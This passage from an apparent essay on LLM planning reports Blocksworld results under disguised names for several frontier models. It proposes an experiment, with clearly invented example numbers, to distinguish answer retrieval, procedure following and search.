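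Newer models lose much less. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight kinds of planning problem. Their 45 Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks. The table gives the number of tasks each model solved, and its last row is a 2026 model:

| Model | All tasks, ordinary names | All tasks, random names | Blocksworld, ordinary | Blocksworld, random |
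|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |

The tasks were new, so the models had no stored plans for them, even with the ordinary names. The drops must therefore come from the disguised tasks being harder to read, or from the model failing to recognise a problem it knows a procedure for. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used substantially more tokens on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

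The model's traces show that it consistently recognised four of the eight kinds of disguised task, including Blocksworld, and never recognised the other four. Disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 for the kinds it recognised and from 141 to 134 for the rest. Recognition therefore doesn't explain why it did so well on the disguised tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's results on Bohnet and colleagues' graph version of Blocksworld, which it solved almost as often as the original, support the same conclusion.

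Solving a disguised puzzle still doesn't show that a model used means-end inference. Corrêa and colleagues report that in Blocksworld, Gemini often followed a recipe that starts by putting every block on the table. Changing the goal can reveal more. Valmeekam and colleagues added an impossible condition to 100 of the small puzzles. o1-preview said that 27 of them had no solution and wrote out a full plan for 54.

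An experimenter could separate harder reading from lost retrieval by disguising some puzzles that a model has trained on and some that it hasn't. Harder reading should lower accuracy on both sets. Any extra drop in accuracy on the puzzles from training would be a sign that the model had been retrieving their answers.

### A design that crosses the three causes

The following proposal is based on this evidence, but none of the studies described here has carried it out. It adds familiarity and token limits to the earlier idea of varying the amount of search while keeping plan length fixed.

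1. Generate a large number of Blocksworld puzzles with the same number of blocks, and keep those with only one shortest plan. Sort them into four groups: plans of 8 or 16 moves, for which a fixed search program expands about 50 or about 500 states.
2. Ask for just one move from the middle of the shortest plan. The answer is then equally long for every puzzle, and the model can't do the work while writing out the plan.
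3. Split each group at random. Train an open model on one half, giving it each puzzle with the answer and a correct trace that the model itself wrote earlier. These puzzles become familiar and the others stay new.
4. Test the model on all the puzzles, first with no limit and then with its trace cut at several lengths.

The random split means that familiar and new puzzles don't differ systematically in wording or difficulty, much as Logan compared practised letters with unpractised ones. The three processes predict different results:

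| Change | Instance retrieval | Procedure execution | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| New puzzle instead of a familiar one | Accuracy collapses | Little change | Little change |
| 16 moves instead of 8, same number of states | No more tokens | Many more tokens | Few more tokens |
| 500 states instead of 50, same plan length | No more tokens | No more tokens, but errors if the procedure misses the shortest plan | Many more tokens |
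| Trace cut short | Little loss | More loss on longer plans | More loss on puzzles with more states |
| Table has room for only three stacks | The old answer, even where it is now wrong | Errors if the procedure needs a clear table | A new plan, perhaps with more tokens |

The test in the last row changes what the actions can do by using a table too small for every block to sit directly on it. A system that picks its moves by their results should adapt, but the recipe of putting every block on the table no longer works.

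Suppose a model produces these invented averages:

| Puzzles | Tokens, new | Tokens, familiar |
|---|---|---|
| 8 moves, 50 states | 500 | 510 |
| 16 moves, 50 states | 900 | 890 |
| 8 moves, 500 states | 530 | 540 |
| 16 moves, 500 states | 940 | 930 |

On the new puzzles, eight extra moves add about 400 tokens, or 50 per move, while 450 extra states add only 30 or 40 tokens. This suggests the model is following a procedure much more than it suggests searching. The familiar puzzles show almost the same pattern, so judging by token counts alone, the model seems to compute those answers too.

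Now suppose that the model solves about 90% of both kinds with its full trace, but that after a cut at 200 tokens it solves 15% of the new puzzles and 75% of the familiar ones. Let *s* be the share of familiar puzzles whose answers it has stored. If stored answers always come out right, and the model solves the other familiar puzzles as often as new ones, then

0.75 = *s* + 0.15 × (1 − *s*)

which gives *s* ≈ 0.71. The model had stored the answers to about 71% of the familiar puzzles and still wrote a full-length trace for them. On the new puzzles it needed the trace.

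A well-guided search could also produce the numbers for the new puzzles, so the experimenter should choose puzzles that require a lot of search even from several programs that are guided in different ways. The small table would also help, because if the model kept trying to move every block onto it, a known procedure would be the better explanation.
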